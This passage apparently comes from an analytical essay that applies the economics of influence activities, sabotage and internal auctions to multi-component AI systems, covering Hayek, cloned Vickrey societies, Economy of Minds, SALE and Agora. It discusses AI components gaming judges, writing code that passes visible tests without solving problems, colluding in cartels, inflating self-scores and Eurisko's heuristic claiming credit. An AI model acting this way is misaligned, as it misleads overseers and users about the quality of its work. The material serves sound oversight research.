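The left side is the value of the offer. The right side is what he would enjoy in the second period by staying without a wage, plus what he gives up in the first period by neglecting his division.

The right-hand side, the benefits a manager loses by rent-seeking, is proportional to productivity θ, so rent-seeking is more attractive to the manager of a weak division. If the strong division is three times as productive, its manager gives up three times as much in benefits by spending an afternoon at a convention. The strong division's manager also expects a large budget next period and already wants to stay, so a modest outside offer gives him no leverage.

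Scharfstein and Stein argue that even if managers in thriving industries get better offers, those offers don't matter to managers who are content where they are. They concede that a large enough advantage would reverse their result.

### How the chief executive pays

So far the model predicts only that managers of weak divisions will extract more compensation. The chief executive decides what form it takes. She enjoys a fraction φ of the firm's output, but any cash she saves on wages is worth its full amount to her, because she can spend it on something she likes, such as travel. Investors can check that she spends the capital budget on physical capital, but they can't dictate which division gets it. She therefore maximizes

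φθ₁*k*(*I*₁) + φθ₂*k*(*I*₂) − *w*₁ − *w*₂.

A numerical example shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose the firm has 100 to invest. Its weak division turns an investment of *I* into 10√*I* of output, and its strong division turns the same investment into 30√*I*. The managers and the chief executive each enjoy 10% of the output they oversee. Only the weak division's manager has an outside offer, which is worth 6.

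| | Investment that maximizes output | What the chief executive chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for the weak division | 10 | 31 |
| Capital for the strong division | 90 | 69 |
| Total output | 316 | 305 |
| Cash paid to the weak division's manager | 2.8 | 0.5 |

She saves 2.4 in wages by tripling the weak division's capital and gives up only 1.1 of her own benefits, while the firm loses 11 of output. She stops adding capital there when another unit would produce 1 + γ/φ times as much in the strong division as in the weak one. That ratio is 2 here because γ and φ are equal. If she valued all of the output, as an owner would, φ would be 1, the ratio would be 1.1, and the weak division would receive about 12 instead of 31.

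Headquarters can take capital from the strong manager without compensating him, because he still has no reason to leave. If he were also about to leave, headquarters would have to compensate him, and taking the capital would save nothing. The distortion therefore depends on both divisions. Scharfstein and Stein call a division's productivity low if its manager seeks rents whatever his rival does, and high if he never seeks them. A manager in the medium range seeks rents only if he expects his rival to do so. These definitions produce five cases, or regions.

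| Region | Weaker division | Stronger division | Who seeks rents | Is investment distorted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High or medium | High | Neither | No |
| 2 | Low | High | The weaker division's manager | Yes, towards the weaker division |
| 3 | Low | Low | Both | No, both managers get cash |
| 4 | Low | Medium | Both | Possibly |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | Neither, or both | Not if neither does; otherwise possibly |

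The managers of the two medium divisions both work if each trusts the other to work. But if each expects the other to seek offers, both seek them, because each fears losing some of his capital to his rival. Both then end up worse off than if neither had started. Splitting the firm in two would prevent this, but it would not help two weak divisions, whose managers would seek rents anyway.

Scharfstein and Stein show that their argument holds even if the chief executive can't pocket unspent wages, as long as she has some other reason to save cash, such as a bonus linked to profits or shares that she plans to sell soon. Investors can't solve the problem by giving her less cash for wages, because she would then rely even more on capital to keep her managers.

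### Is it the chief executive's fault?

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) also predict that weak divisions will receive extra capital, but they don't blame the chief executive. In their model, as Scharfstein and Stein describe it, a principal divides the capital and favours the weaker division because this makes it cooperate better when the divisions produce something together. Investors would make the same choice in the principal's position.

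Rajan, Servaes and Zingales's evidence fits either explanation. Compared with specialized firms, diversified firms put relatively more money into weak lines of business and less into strong ones. The pattern was strongest where the prospects of a firm's divisions differed most, and the firms that misallocated most tended to trade at the largest discounts. Those discounts are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to diversify.

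The two theories differ on whether the chief executive's own incentives should matter. Scharfstein (1998) found that investment by conglomerates' divisions barely responded to the opportunities in their industries, but responded more when top managers owned a larger share of the firm, which favours the theory that the chief executive is an agent. Chevalier (1999) objected that divisions of conglomerates may differ from specialized firms in ways that comparisons between them miss. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (1999) therefore compared the same divisions before and after their parent firms spun them off, and found that investment followed opportunities more closely after the spin-off.

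All this evidence concerns where the money went. It doesn't reveal what managers did to get it, or what their efforts cost.

### What a contest costs

Rivalry between departments can waste a lot of money. Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), in *Distributional conflict in organizations*, quote an account of the retailer Sears, whose buyers told suppliers to overcharge Sears's own stores. On a drill that cost $9 to make, the overcharge was about $18. The supplier sent part of the profit back to a fund that the buyers controlled. Store managers eventually accused the buyers of spending the fund on themselves, and meanwhile Sears's retail prices rose above its competitors'.

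A simple contest gives a sense of how much rivals may be willing to spend. Four people compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of everyone's total effort. If he spends *r* and the others together spend *R*, he can expect

100*r*/(*r* + *R*) − *r*.

He spends until another unit of effort raises his expected prize by only one unit, which happens when 100*R*/(*r* + *R*)² = 1. If four identical rivals compete, *R* = 3*r* and each spends 18.75. Together they spend 75 to win 100, so each expects a net gain of only 6.25.

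Suppose instead that the four belong to two divisions of two. The divisions compete first, and then the members of the winning division compete with each other for the prize. In the second round, each of the two spends 25, for a total of 50. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so he can expect to be left with 25. In the first round, therefore, a victory for his division is worth only 25 to him. If members decide individually how much to contribute to their division's effort, each division spends 6.25 in that round. Total spending across both rounds is 12.5 + 50 = 62.5.

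Inderst and colleagues reach the same figures with a general model in which rivals divide the prize in proportion to their effort. For *K* equal divisions of *n* people, the share of the prize that they spend is

(*n* − 1)/*n* within the divisions, plus (*K* − 1)/(*Kn*²) between them.

With two divisions of two people each, the total is ½ + ⅛, or 62.5%. Grouping saves more when there are more rivals. Sixteen people would spend 93.75% in a single contest but about 72% in eight pairs.

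This contradicts Milgrom and Roberts's expectation that adding a layer of management gives people more opportunities for influence and so raises its cost. The extra layer does create more contests, but fewer people compete in each one, and the divisions put less into competing with each other because the winners will have to compete again over what they win. The saving disappears if the people who represent the divisions don't have to share. If each division had a head who valued the whole 100 as his own, the two heads would spend a total of 50 in the first round. Another 50 would be spent in the second, using up the entire prize.

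Each member of a larger division keeps less of what the division wins, and so contributes less to winning it. The formulas of Inderst and colleagues imply that a two-member division competing with a four-member one would capture 80% of the budget. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales had found that small divisions received transfers even when their opportunities were below the firm's average. They took this as evidence against influence costs because they assumed that large divisions have more influence. Inderst and colleagues reply that small divisions may have more.

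These calculations treat all the effort as waste. Inderst and colleagues acknowledge that in a richer model, the principal might learn something from it about how productive each unit is. An overseer who judges a contest between AI components usually hopes to learn the same thing from their efforts.

### A laboratory test of exaggeration

Firms seldom record their employees' attempts to impress the boss, so *On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2015) studied them in small firms set up in a laboratory at Chapman University. The 248 students worked in 62 groups, each with one manager and three workers. In each of five ten-minute periods, everyone could add up tables of 36 numbers or browse the internet. A correct table earned the group 60 cents and a wrong one cost it 30 cents. The manager always received 40% of the total. In half the groups each worker received 20%,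 and in the other half the manager divided the remaining 60% among the workers as she liked.

In some groups of each type, workers also had a "boost" button. It added any amount they chose to the output the manager saw for them, but then froze their screen for 30 seconds, about half the time it took to complete a table. The manager always learned the group's true total, so she could tell when someone had exaggerated but usually not who.

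When managers set the pay, 79% of workers with the button used it at least once, and 55% used it in an average period. About two-thirds of the exaggerations in a period amounted to two tables or fewer. These small exaggerations raised a worker's share of the group's income by nearly four percentage points, while larger ones brought no detectable gain.

The table gives average output per group in each period.

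| | No boost button | Boost button |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sets the pay | $18.62 | $16.25 |
| Equal pay | $16.34 | $17.64 |

With discretionary pay, the button reduced output by almost 13%. Frozen screens took up less than 5% of the workers' time, so they can't directly account for the whole loss. Corgnet and colleagues attribute it to the weaker incentives managers gave workers. Among managers who checked on their workers, each extra percentage point in a worker's apparent share of output brought him about 0.57 points more of the group's income without the button, but only about 0.25 points more with it. Better workers also lost their advantage in pay. Managers had good reason to distrust the figures, but their distrust weakened honest workers' incentive to work hard.

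In the second column, equal pay produced $1.39 more than discretionary pay when workers could exaggerate, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment provides better evidence that exaggeration removed the advantage of discretion, because the change in the gap between the two pay schemes was significant. Managers with discretion could also choose equal pay, and did so about a quarter of the time.

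Equal pay didn't stop the exaggeration either. In an average period, 36% of workers with equal pay still pressed the button, although it could not earn them anything. Corgnet and colleagues suspect these workers wanted to look good to the manager. Milgrom and Roberts's remedies remove the material reward for influence, so they would not affect this motive.

### Winning by making the rival worse

The workers in that experiment could exaggerate their own output but not damage anyone else's, whereas rivals in many contests can do both. In economics, a tournament is a contest that rewards relative rather than absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen showed in 1981 that a suitable gap between the winner's pay and the loser's can motivate effort even when an employer can only rank her workers. But as Lazear pointed out in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the same gap also motivates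 workers to sabotage each other.

Suppose two workers compete, and each can raise his own output by *e* or lower his rival's by *s*. Only the difference between their outputs determines who wins, so a unit of sabotage helps him as much as a unit of effort. Let *x* be the value to him of one more unit of either, which is proportional to the prize gap. If effort costs him *e*²/2 and sabotage costs him *s*², each chooses *e* = *x* and *s* = *x*/2. Each worker's output is then *e* − *s* = *x*/2, so sabotage destroys half of what effort creates.

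The employer should respond by shrinking the prize gap. Without sabotage, output minus the cost of effort is *x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = 1. With sabotage, output minus the costs of effort and sabotage is *x*/2 − 3*x*²/4, which is highest at *x* = ⅓, so the best prize gap in this example is a third as large. If sabotage cost the same as effort, the two would cancel, and a bigger prize gap would produce more of both but no extra output.

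This gives a firm a reason to narrow pay gaps even when nobody can fool the judge. A judge who measures both outputs perfectly may still reward a worker who damaged his rival's. Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the theory in the laboratory and report in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) that effort and sabotage both increased with the gap between the prizes. They also found that people sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage".

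Rivals who help judge each other can game the evaluation more easily, by marking each other down. Corgnet and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) in which workers prepared letters and envelopes and competed for a prize. In one version a supervisor assessed their output, and in the other their peers' assessments counted too. When peers' assessments counted, workers understated each other's output to improve their own chances, and they produced less than under the supervisor alone. Components of an AI system have the same opportunity if they bid against each other and score each other's plans.

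### What this predicts for AI components

None of these studies involved AI, so what follows is inference. The first prediction is that components that are weak relative to their task will gain most from persuasion. Persuasion adds little to a component's chances if it can already solve the problem, but a component that can't may have no other way to earn reward, so training will reinforce whatever persuasion works. Leading coding models tend to obtain answers on hard problems instead of deriving them, which fits this prediction, though they were exploiting tests, not persuading a judge.

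There are two reasons to doubt this prediction. A language model has to divide its effort between persuasion and work, as Scharfstein and Stein's managers do, only if something limits its output or computation. And a weak model may be as bad at persuading as it is at solving problems, much as the manager of a weak division may struggle to attract outside offers. One could test the prediction by training components of different ability against the same judge and measuring how often each wins with a wrong answer. If the prediction is right, the weaker components should win a larger share of their contests that way, and the difference should grow with training.

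Some of the firms' remedies also work for AI systems, where they may be easier to apply. Headquarters struggles to keep a promise to ignore lobbying, but a developer can write a program that never shows the judge a component's description of its own work. A word limit on an AI critic similarly restricts its access to the judge. As in firms, the information withheld might have been useful to the judge. The developer can also reduce the reward for beating a rival relative to the reward for correct work, which should discourage sabotage where one component can alter another's files or criticize its answers.

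The second prediction is that a judge that is itself an imperfect agent will add its own distortion. Suppose a model assigns work to two coding agents, and its developer rewards it mainly for finishing quickly and only slightly for the quality of the code. The weaker agent disputes every decision that goes against it. Giving that agent some of the work may be the quickest way to end the dispute, even if the model can identify which agent writes better code. By analogy with the firm, this should happen most when the agents are very unequal and the better one doesn't dispute anything.

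To solve this problem, the developer would have to change what she rewards the judge for. Making the judge more accurate would not help, because it hasn't misjudged the agents. She can check whether this change is necessary by keeping the agents and their work the same, training the judge under a different reward, and seeing whether it assigns the work differently.

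## Can an internal auction make self-interested components do useful work?

An auction can divide up work without anyone deciding which component deserves it. Components bid for the right to act, the highest bidder acts, and those that pay more than they earn eventually run out of money. This kind of auction needs someone to judge only the finished result, unlike winner-picking in a firm, where headquarters must be able to rank projects.

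John Holland proposed such an auction, the *bucket brigade*, in 1985. Its components were simple rules, each with a condition and an action. A component that wins the right to act pays its bid to the component that acted just before it, then collects the next winner's bid.

Suppose components A, B and C act in that order on a task that pays 10 when C finishes it. A bids 5, B bids 8 and C bids 9. No component acted before A, so A's 5 goes to the house, an account that belongs to no component.

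| Component | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to the house | 8 from B | 3 |
| B | 8 to A | 9 from C | 1 |
| C | 9 to B | 10 from the world | 1 |

Payments between components cancel, so the three profits add up to what the world paid minus the opening bid, 10 − 5 = 5. The same is true of a chain of any length, so the components as a group can't earn more than the world pays them, no matter how they trade.

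A earns money even though the world pays only C. Suppose all three start by bidding 1 and each has rivals who can do the same job. Whenever a job brings in a large profit, rivals bid for it until the winning bid is 1 less than the job earned last time.

| Round | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Profits of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0, 8, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7, 1, 1 |
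| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the first round, C keeps nearly all of the reward. Other components then compete for C's job and raise its price to 9, which goes to B. B has to pay most of that to A, because other components compete for B's job too. Credit moves back one step per round and eventually reaches components that acted long before the reward arrived.

If D outbids B with 8.5 and leaves the task in such a bad state that the highest bid to continue it is 2, D loses 6.5. It will go bankrupt after a few losses like that.

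### Three conditions

Systems built on Holland's scheme rarely sustained chains of more than a few components. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blamed the rules of those economies and built one with stricter rules, called Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek requires that everything have an owner, that trades be voluntary, and that trades conserve money, so that whatever one component pays, another receives.

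Hayek meets the first condition by auctioning the whole task, in its current state, to one component at a time. Only the owner can act on the task, collect a reward from it or sell it. Trades are voluntary because an owner can keep the task by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing since it pays itself.

Together, the conditions make it hard to profit without being useful. Suppose a newcomer wants B's job in the chain above. B earns 9 from C, so it can match any bid up to 9. The newcomer will profit only if it sells its work for more than 9, and a buyer will pay that much only if it expects to get even more. At the end of the chain, the extra money has to come from the world. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that a new component can make money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system.

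The argument assumes that components turn down unprofitable trades. Hayek's components start as random computer code, so they don't do this at first, but those that trade at a loss go broke. Each component is a small program with its own wealth. Before an auction, it simulates its actions on the task and calculates a number to estimate what the result would be worth. It bids that number, or all its wealth if it has less. Rich components create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital from their own funds and take about a tenth of the copies' profits. The system charges a tiny tax for computation and deletes components whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

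Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template. The system must move blocks one at a time among the other three until a particular stack matches the template, then signal that it has finished. It earns a reward only if the stack is correct. With 200 blocks to match, hundreds of components may have to act before it is clear whether they succeeded.

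Hayek solved nearly all problems with 100-block templates, and its best run solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks. It used a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. A neural network with the same function reached eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without an internal market, reached four or five. Without the function, Hayek still reached about 50 blocks.

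A division of labour had developed without anyone programming it. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding right ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. Stackers bid in line with how many blocks they would leave correct, so the one that made the most progress tended to win. Cleaners bid a modest fixed amount, so they won only when the stack was in bad shape.

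On Rubik's cube, Hayek got about half of a scrambled cube right and then stopped improving. The next useful sequence of moves was too long for random mutation to find, and an auction can reward a useful component only after something has produced it.

### Breaking the conditions

Baum and Durdanovic also ran Hayek with its conditions broken. When they gave new components money from outside, or when a bug let components create money, the components quickly learned to exploit the extra money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax was too high and money drained away, the economy collapsed into essentially random components.

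In another test, they picked the auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, instead of always choosing the highest bidder. Some researchers had recommended this method for Holland's systems. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. Under this rule, an owner can no longer be sure of keeping the task by outbidding everyone else, and a component with a poor plan and a low bid can take over a nearly finished stack.

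They describe the runs with extra money only in words, so it is hard to say how much extra money an economy can tolerate. But the six-block result differs sharply from that of the unmodified system, and both results fit the theory.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had run into a related problem in the early 1980s. Eurisko searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, including heuristics for finding other heuristics. It kept a record on each concept, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. A "Worth" entry rose or fell with experience, to a maximum of 1,000, and a "My Creator" entry named the concept's creator. At first these entries all named Lenat, but as the program ran, the names of heuristics increasingly replaced his. According to the web forum LessWrong, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics,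 which would cause Eurisko to use it more often.

This is a very simple form of gaming, and it required no intention to deceive. A rule that happened to write its name in the right place got more use. The heuristic paid nothing to claim the credit and took no money from anyone, so no other part of Eurisko had a reason to contest the claim. In a bucket brigade, by contrast, a component gets credit only when another component pays for it. Miller and Drexler (1988) had compared Eurisko with markets and biological ecosystems in *Comparative Ecology*, and Baum and Durdanovic drew on that work when they listed Eurisko among the systems that fail to enforce property rights.

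Holland's systems had a subtler version of the same problem. Many components could be active at once and share the reward, so a component could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had done harm.

### Why pay the second-highest bid?

In Holland's auction and in Hayek, the winner pays what it bid, so a component that expects to earn 10 has a reason to bid less than 10. How much less depends on what its rivals will bid. If C has no serious rival, it can bid 1 and keep 9. B then receives only 1, which does not reflect the value of its work.

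William Vickrey's 1961 *second-price auction* removes this reason to bid low. The highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a component and the highest rival bid is 8. Any bid above 8 wins and pays 8, for a profit of 2, so bidding 9 instead of 10 saves nothing and bidding 7 loses the profit. If the rival bids 12, the component can win only by paying 12 for something worth 10. Bidding 10 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

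Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, linked a series of these auctions into a chain. The winner of each auction earns

*r* + γ*b*′ − *p*,

where *r* is any immediate reward from the world, *b*′ is the highest bid in the next auction, γ is a discount for delay, and *p* is the second-highest bid in the current auction. Ideally each component would bid the total reward the system can expect if that component acts now and the best available component acts at every later step. If they all did this, the highest bidder would always be the right one to act.

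But the payments no longer balance. If the two highest bids in an auction are 100 and 8, the winner pays 8, while the component before it receives 100. No component pays the other 92, so the earlier component will overvalue whatever it did to attract such a bid. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Passing on only the 8 would balance the payments, but it could underpay the earlier component. If the best successor would earn 10 from the task and the runner-up only 3, the earlier component would receive 3 for making the 10 possible.

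Chang and colleagues solve this by including at least two copies of every component, a design they call the cloned Vickrey society. Two clones do the same work, so the job is worth the same to both. If both bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal, and the winner pays exactly what the previous component receives. They prove that truthful bidding by everyone is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no component can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs.

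The proof does not establish that components will reach this equilibrium, and there can be worse ones. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a job is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins even though the job is worth less to it. It pays nothing, so it has no reason to change its bid, and the second would have to pay 100 to take over. In theory, adding clones that also bid 0 would not break this equilibrium, but in training the clones are extra rivals that may learn to bid close to the job's real value.

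A Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains from one component changing its bid alone, so components can still gain by colluding. Suppose a job is worth 10 to each of two clones and their closest rival bids 3. If the clones compete, the price is 10 and neither profits. If one agrees to bid nothing, the price falls to 3 and they have 7 to share.

The proof also assumes that each bidder knows what the task is worth in its current state. This matters for oversight because each buyer in the chain in effect judges the previous component's work. Suppose half the work that reaches C has a hidden flaw that makes it worthless, and the rest is worth 10. If C can't tell them apart, it will pay at most 5 for either. A careful B then earns no more than a careless one, and if care takes more computation, the careful one goes broke first.

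### What the clones did in practice

Chang and colleagues trained their components to bid instead of telling them what each job was worth. In one test, the system started at one end of a row of six positions and earned a reward of 0.8 for reaching the other end within 20 steps. One kind of component moved it left and the other moved it right. Because the components drew their bids at random from learned ranges, clones seldom bid the same amount, so the researchers had to choose which bid to pass back.

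When the auction charged the second-highest bid but passed back the highest, the component that moved left outbid the one that moved right, even with clones. When it both charged and passed back the second-highest bid, money was conserved, but without clones the bids fell almost to zero. With clones, this second rule brought bids closest to their ideal values, and the system learned the route with the least training.

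The cloned society also adapted to a new goal faster than a single learner did. Both chose among the same ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching a green or a blue square, and the researchers then moved the reward from the green square to the blue one. These were small tasks with a handful of skills. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) say that one of the field's greatest needs is still to establish when such markets converge on good behaviour.

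### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies Holland's payment rule to language models. Its agents all run on one model with fixed weights and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has two prompts. The model uses the first, called the trigger, to decide whether the agent should act now, and the second tells the agent what to do. Each agent also has some wealth and a fixed bid. At each step, the agents whose triggers return a yes enter the auction. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task.

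A new agent bids slightly more than the agents it first competes against, so it wins its first auction and gets tried out. Its bid never changes after that. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Because a bid is a payment rather than a plan or a claim of confidence, an agent can't win by describing itself well.

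Fixed bids can still come to reflect value because the population of agents changes. An agent that bids more than its work brings in goes bankrupt, and the system removes it and may add a version with a corrected prompt. Agents also pay a periodic rent, so one that never acts slowly loses money. Rich agents produce mutated copies, which enter with slightly higher bids and take over the work. Qi and colleagues prove that in a recurring situation, the highest surviving bid ends up no higher than the value of the best available specialist, and falls short of it by at most the amount newcomers add to their bids. The proof requires stable payoffs and a steady chance that mutation will produce a nearly ideal specialist.

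The researchers restricted the agents so that none could easily do a whole task alone. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only short outputs. In financial research, each agent had only one of four tools. The table compares the trained populations with other systems.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
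| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one agent with all the tools |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best for a system of evolving agents |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 for a program that evolves code |

On mathematics, the economy beat the unrestricted agent only in its best run and did worse on average. Still, its agents had started at 15.9%, so training helped a great deal. The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so a lead of five percentage points is one question. The data-transfer result is stronger, because the economy's three attempts averaged well below the rival's cost, and it used 30 rounds where the rival used 300. The economy also beat a single agent by about 9% on a fifth task, choosing how to run neural networks on a chip.

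None of this shows that an economy is the best use of a given amount of computing. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the team has tested only 10 to 17 agents at a time and still plans to compare economies with stronger single models on equal computing budgets.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to find out which ones mattered. On financial research, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without mutated copies of rich agents, and to 26.0% without new agents based on failed ones. Replacing and improving agents therefore seems to have contributed much more than the auction. On mathematics, multiplying the rent by ten, or making the reward much larger or smaller, lowered scores by between two and five points on average.

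To test whether a generalist would take over, Qi and colleagues added one with all four tools to the financial economy. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks and then dwindled to a single agent, while specialists in company filings and web search grew to five to eight agents each. The researchers attribute this to the prompts. The specialists' prompts became precise about a few common mistakes, such as using figures from the wrong fiscal year, while the generalist's filled up with general cautions. But the generalist ran on the same underlying model as its rivals, so the test doesn't show whether specialists would survive against a much stronger generalist.

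### Did anyone check for gaming?

Qi and colleagues measured how well the agents did their tasks, but they addressed gaming and safety only in theory. They prove that a "malicious" agent eventually goes bankrupt, but they define "malicious" as bidding more than its work earns, which leaves out an agent that earns its money by deceiving the user. They also acknowledge that bankruptcy may not stop a cartel. Payments within a cartel cancel out, so it can survive, or even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

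The economy may also have a loophole like the one that ruined some of Baum and Durdanovic's runs. New agents receive starting wealth, and the published training procedure shows no matching charge to their parents. A newcomer that overbids pays some of this money to the agent that acted before it. An agent could therefore profit for a while from newcomers' starting wealth by creating situations in which they bid. Fixed bids and rent probably limit the damage, but it would be worth tracing how much of each surviving agent's income ultimately came from environmental reward.

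The use of verifiers in one of the scientific runs is also relevant to oversight. An early success on a physics problem took ten steps, three of them by a verifier that checked the executor's work. A later problem, on purifying proteins, took only three steps and received full marks. Verifiers were available, but their triggers returned "no". By then the executor's prompt included many of the same checks, such as substituting an answer back into the original equations. Verifiers were used again on some later problems, so they had not been eliminated from the economy. But an agent that checks its own work gives an overseer less assurance than a separate verifier does, and the auction doesn't account for that difference unless it affects the score.

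### The auction is only as good as the reward

Even an ideal auction aligns components only with the reward the system receives from outside. Suppose a developer pays 10 whenever a program passes its visible tests. An honest coding component passes 60% of the time, so the right to act is worth 6 to it. Another component reads the tests and writes code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. It passes 95% of the time, so it can bid up to 9.5 and will win the auction.

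All of Baum and Durdanovic's conditions can hold here. The cheating component owns the task, pays a willing seller and creates no money. The bucket brigade then spreads the incentive to cheat. A planning component that used to earn up to 6 for handing over a task can now earn up to 9.5 if it leaves the tests where the cheating component can read them. The components will reach this arrangement sooner if the auction is more efficient.

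Adding a verifier would not help unless the developer also changed the reward. A verifier that bought the finished code for 9.5 and replaced it with an honest attempt would own something worth 6 and lose 3.5, so components that expose cheating would go bankrupt.

The developer could inspect some finished programs herself and fine the cheating component when she catches it. The expected fine would have to exceed 3.5 to make honest work more profitable. If she inspects one program in ten, the fine has to be more than 35. But a component with a wealth of 20 can pay at most 20, so she would have to inspect more than 17.5% of its programs.

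## What happens when components win work by describing their own merits?

In a bucket brigade, a component that bids more than its work brings in loses money. Other AI systems accept a plan, a stated level of confidence or a sales pitch as a bid. These bids take almost no effort to produce, so a component can exaggerate and win work that a rival would have done better. How often that happens depends on what the judge can check the bid against, and on whether the components can learn which bids win.

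### Plans as bids

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* calls its auction SALE. The bidders are four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest costs $0.36 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the smallest $0.05. The smallest agent does about 90% as well as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but only about 21% as well on tasks that take up to an hour. The system therefore needs a way to tell which tasks the smallest agent can handle.

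The auction estimates agent *i*'s cost from its price *pᵢ* and the length *Lᵢ* of its plan, and the plan's value from two kinds of evidence:

*Cᵢ* = *a* × *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ*

*Vᵢ* = *b* × *Hᵢ* + Σⱼ *wⱼgⱼᵢ*

*Hᵢ* measures how unpredictable the plan's wording was to the model that wrote it, which the researchers treat as a sign of real content. *gⱼᵢ* is the score from 0 to 5 that juror *j* gives the plan. The researchers tuned the weights *a*, *b* and *wⱼ* on a set of training tasks. The agent with the lowest *C* − *V* gets the job.

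Every bidder also sits on the jury, so an agent can win a close contest by scoring its own plan generously. Suppose *a* is 0.05, each juror's score counts half, both plans are 200 tokens long, and we ignore *H*. The largest agent's plan costs 3.6 and gets 18 points from the jury, for a total of 3.6 − 9 = −5.4. The smallest agent's plan costs 0.5 and gets 11 points, for a higher total of −5.0, so it loses. If the smallest agent had given its own plan a 5 instead of a 3, its total would have been −6.0 and it would have won.

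The other three jurors limit this, and the penalty for length discourages padding. But an agent loses nothing if its plan wins and then fails. The agents in these tests do not seem to have abused their votes, since results got worse when the researchers removed self-scoring.

SALE also lets losing bidders try again. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner see pairs of winning and losing plans from similar past tasks, and may submit a revised plan. The memory that supplies these pairs records which plan won the auction, not whether the winner solved the task, so agents learn from it which plans the jury favors. Over the test, the smallest agent's cumulative share of the work rose from 3.7% to 11.1% on search tasks and from 1.4% to 5.3% on coding.

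| | Largest agent alone | SALE without memory | SALE with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tasks solved | 63.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Price per million tokens, search | $0.36 | $0.24 | $0.21 |
| Coding tasks solved | 58.4% | 59.9% | 61.1% |
| Price per million tokens, coding | $0.36 | $0.27 | $0.27 |

The success rate rose slightly even as weaker agents won more work, which suggests that the revised plans didn't merely look better. They more often named specific tools and added tests or cross-checks, though they also had a tidier layout. Still, nobody trained these agents' weights to win, and the memory covered only a few hundred tasks. A developer who planned to run such an auction for longer could store whether each winning plan worked, so the agents could learn which plans succeed.

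### Confidence as a bid

*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the separate steps of a problem between two models. Each model outputs a probability that it will get the step right. These probabilities tend to be too high. For one of the Qwen3 models, they differed from the actual success rate by 36 percentage points on average.

Agora therefore doesn't use the stated number directly. It groups past questions by similarity and works out how often each model was right when it claimed a given level of confidence on questions of that type. Suppose one model says 0.95 but has been right only 60% of the time when it said so, while the other says 0.75 and has been right 70% of the time. The second model now has the better claim. Its bid is

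*b* = *p*^γ − β*C*,

where *p* is the calibrated probability and *C* combines price and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ is at most 1 and makes differences near certainty count for less. The developer raises β to save money. On a test of visual mathematics, raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%.

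The comparison with and without calibration shows how much an auction loses by taking bidders at their word.

| Test | Best single model | Auction on stated confidence | Auction on calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific coding | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about research papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
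| Visual mathematics | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five tests, the auction without calibration did worse than using the better model for everything. The mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so its differences amount to one or two answers. Calibration barely helped on scientific coding, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to calibrating the models on competition programming instead.

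As in SALE, nobody had trained the bidders to win. Each model reported its confidence when asked and gained nothing from winning the job. Their overconfidence was a stable error, which is easier to correct than strategic exaggeration.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

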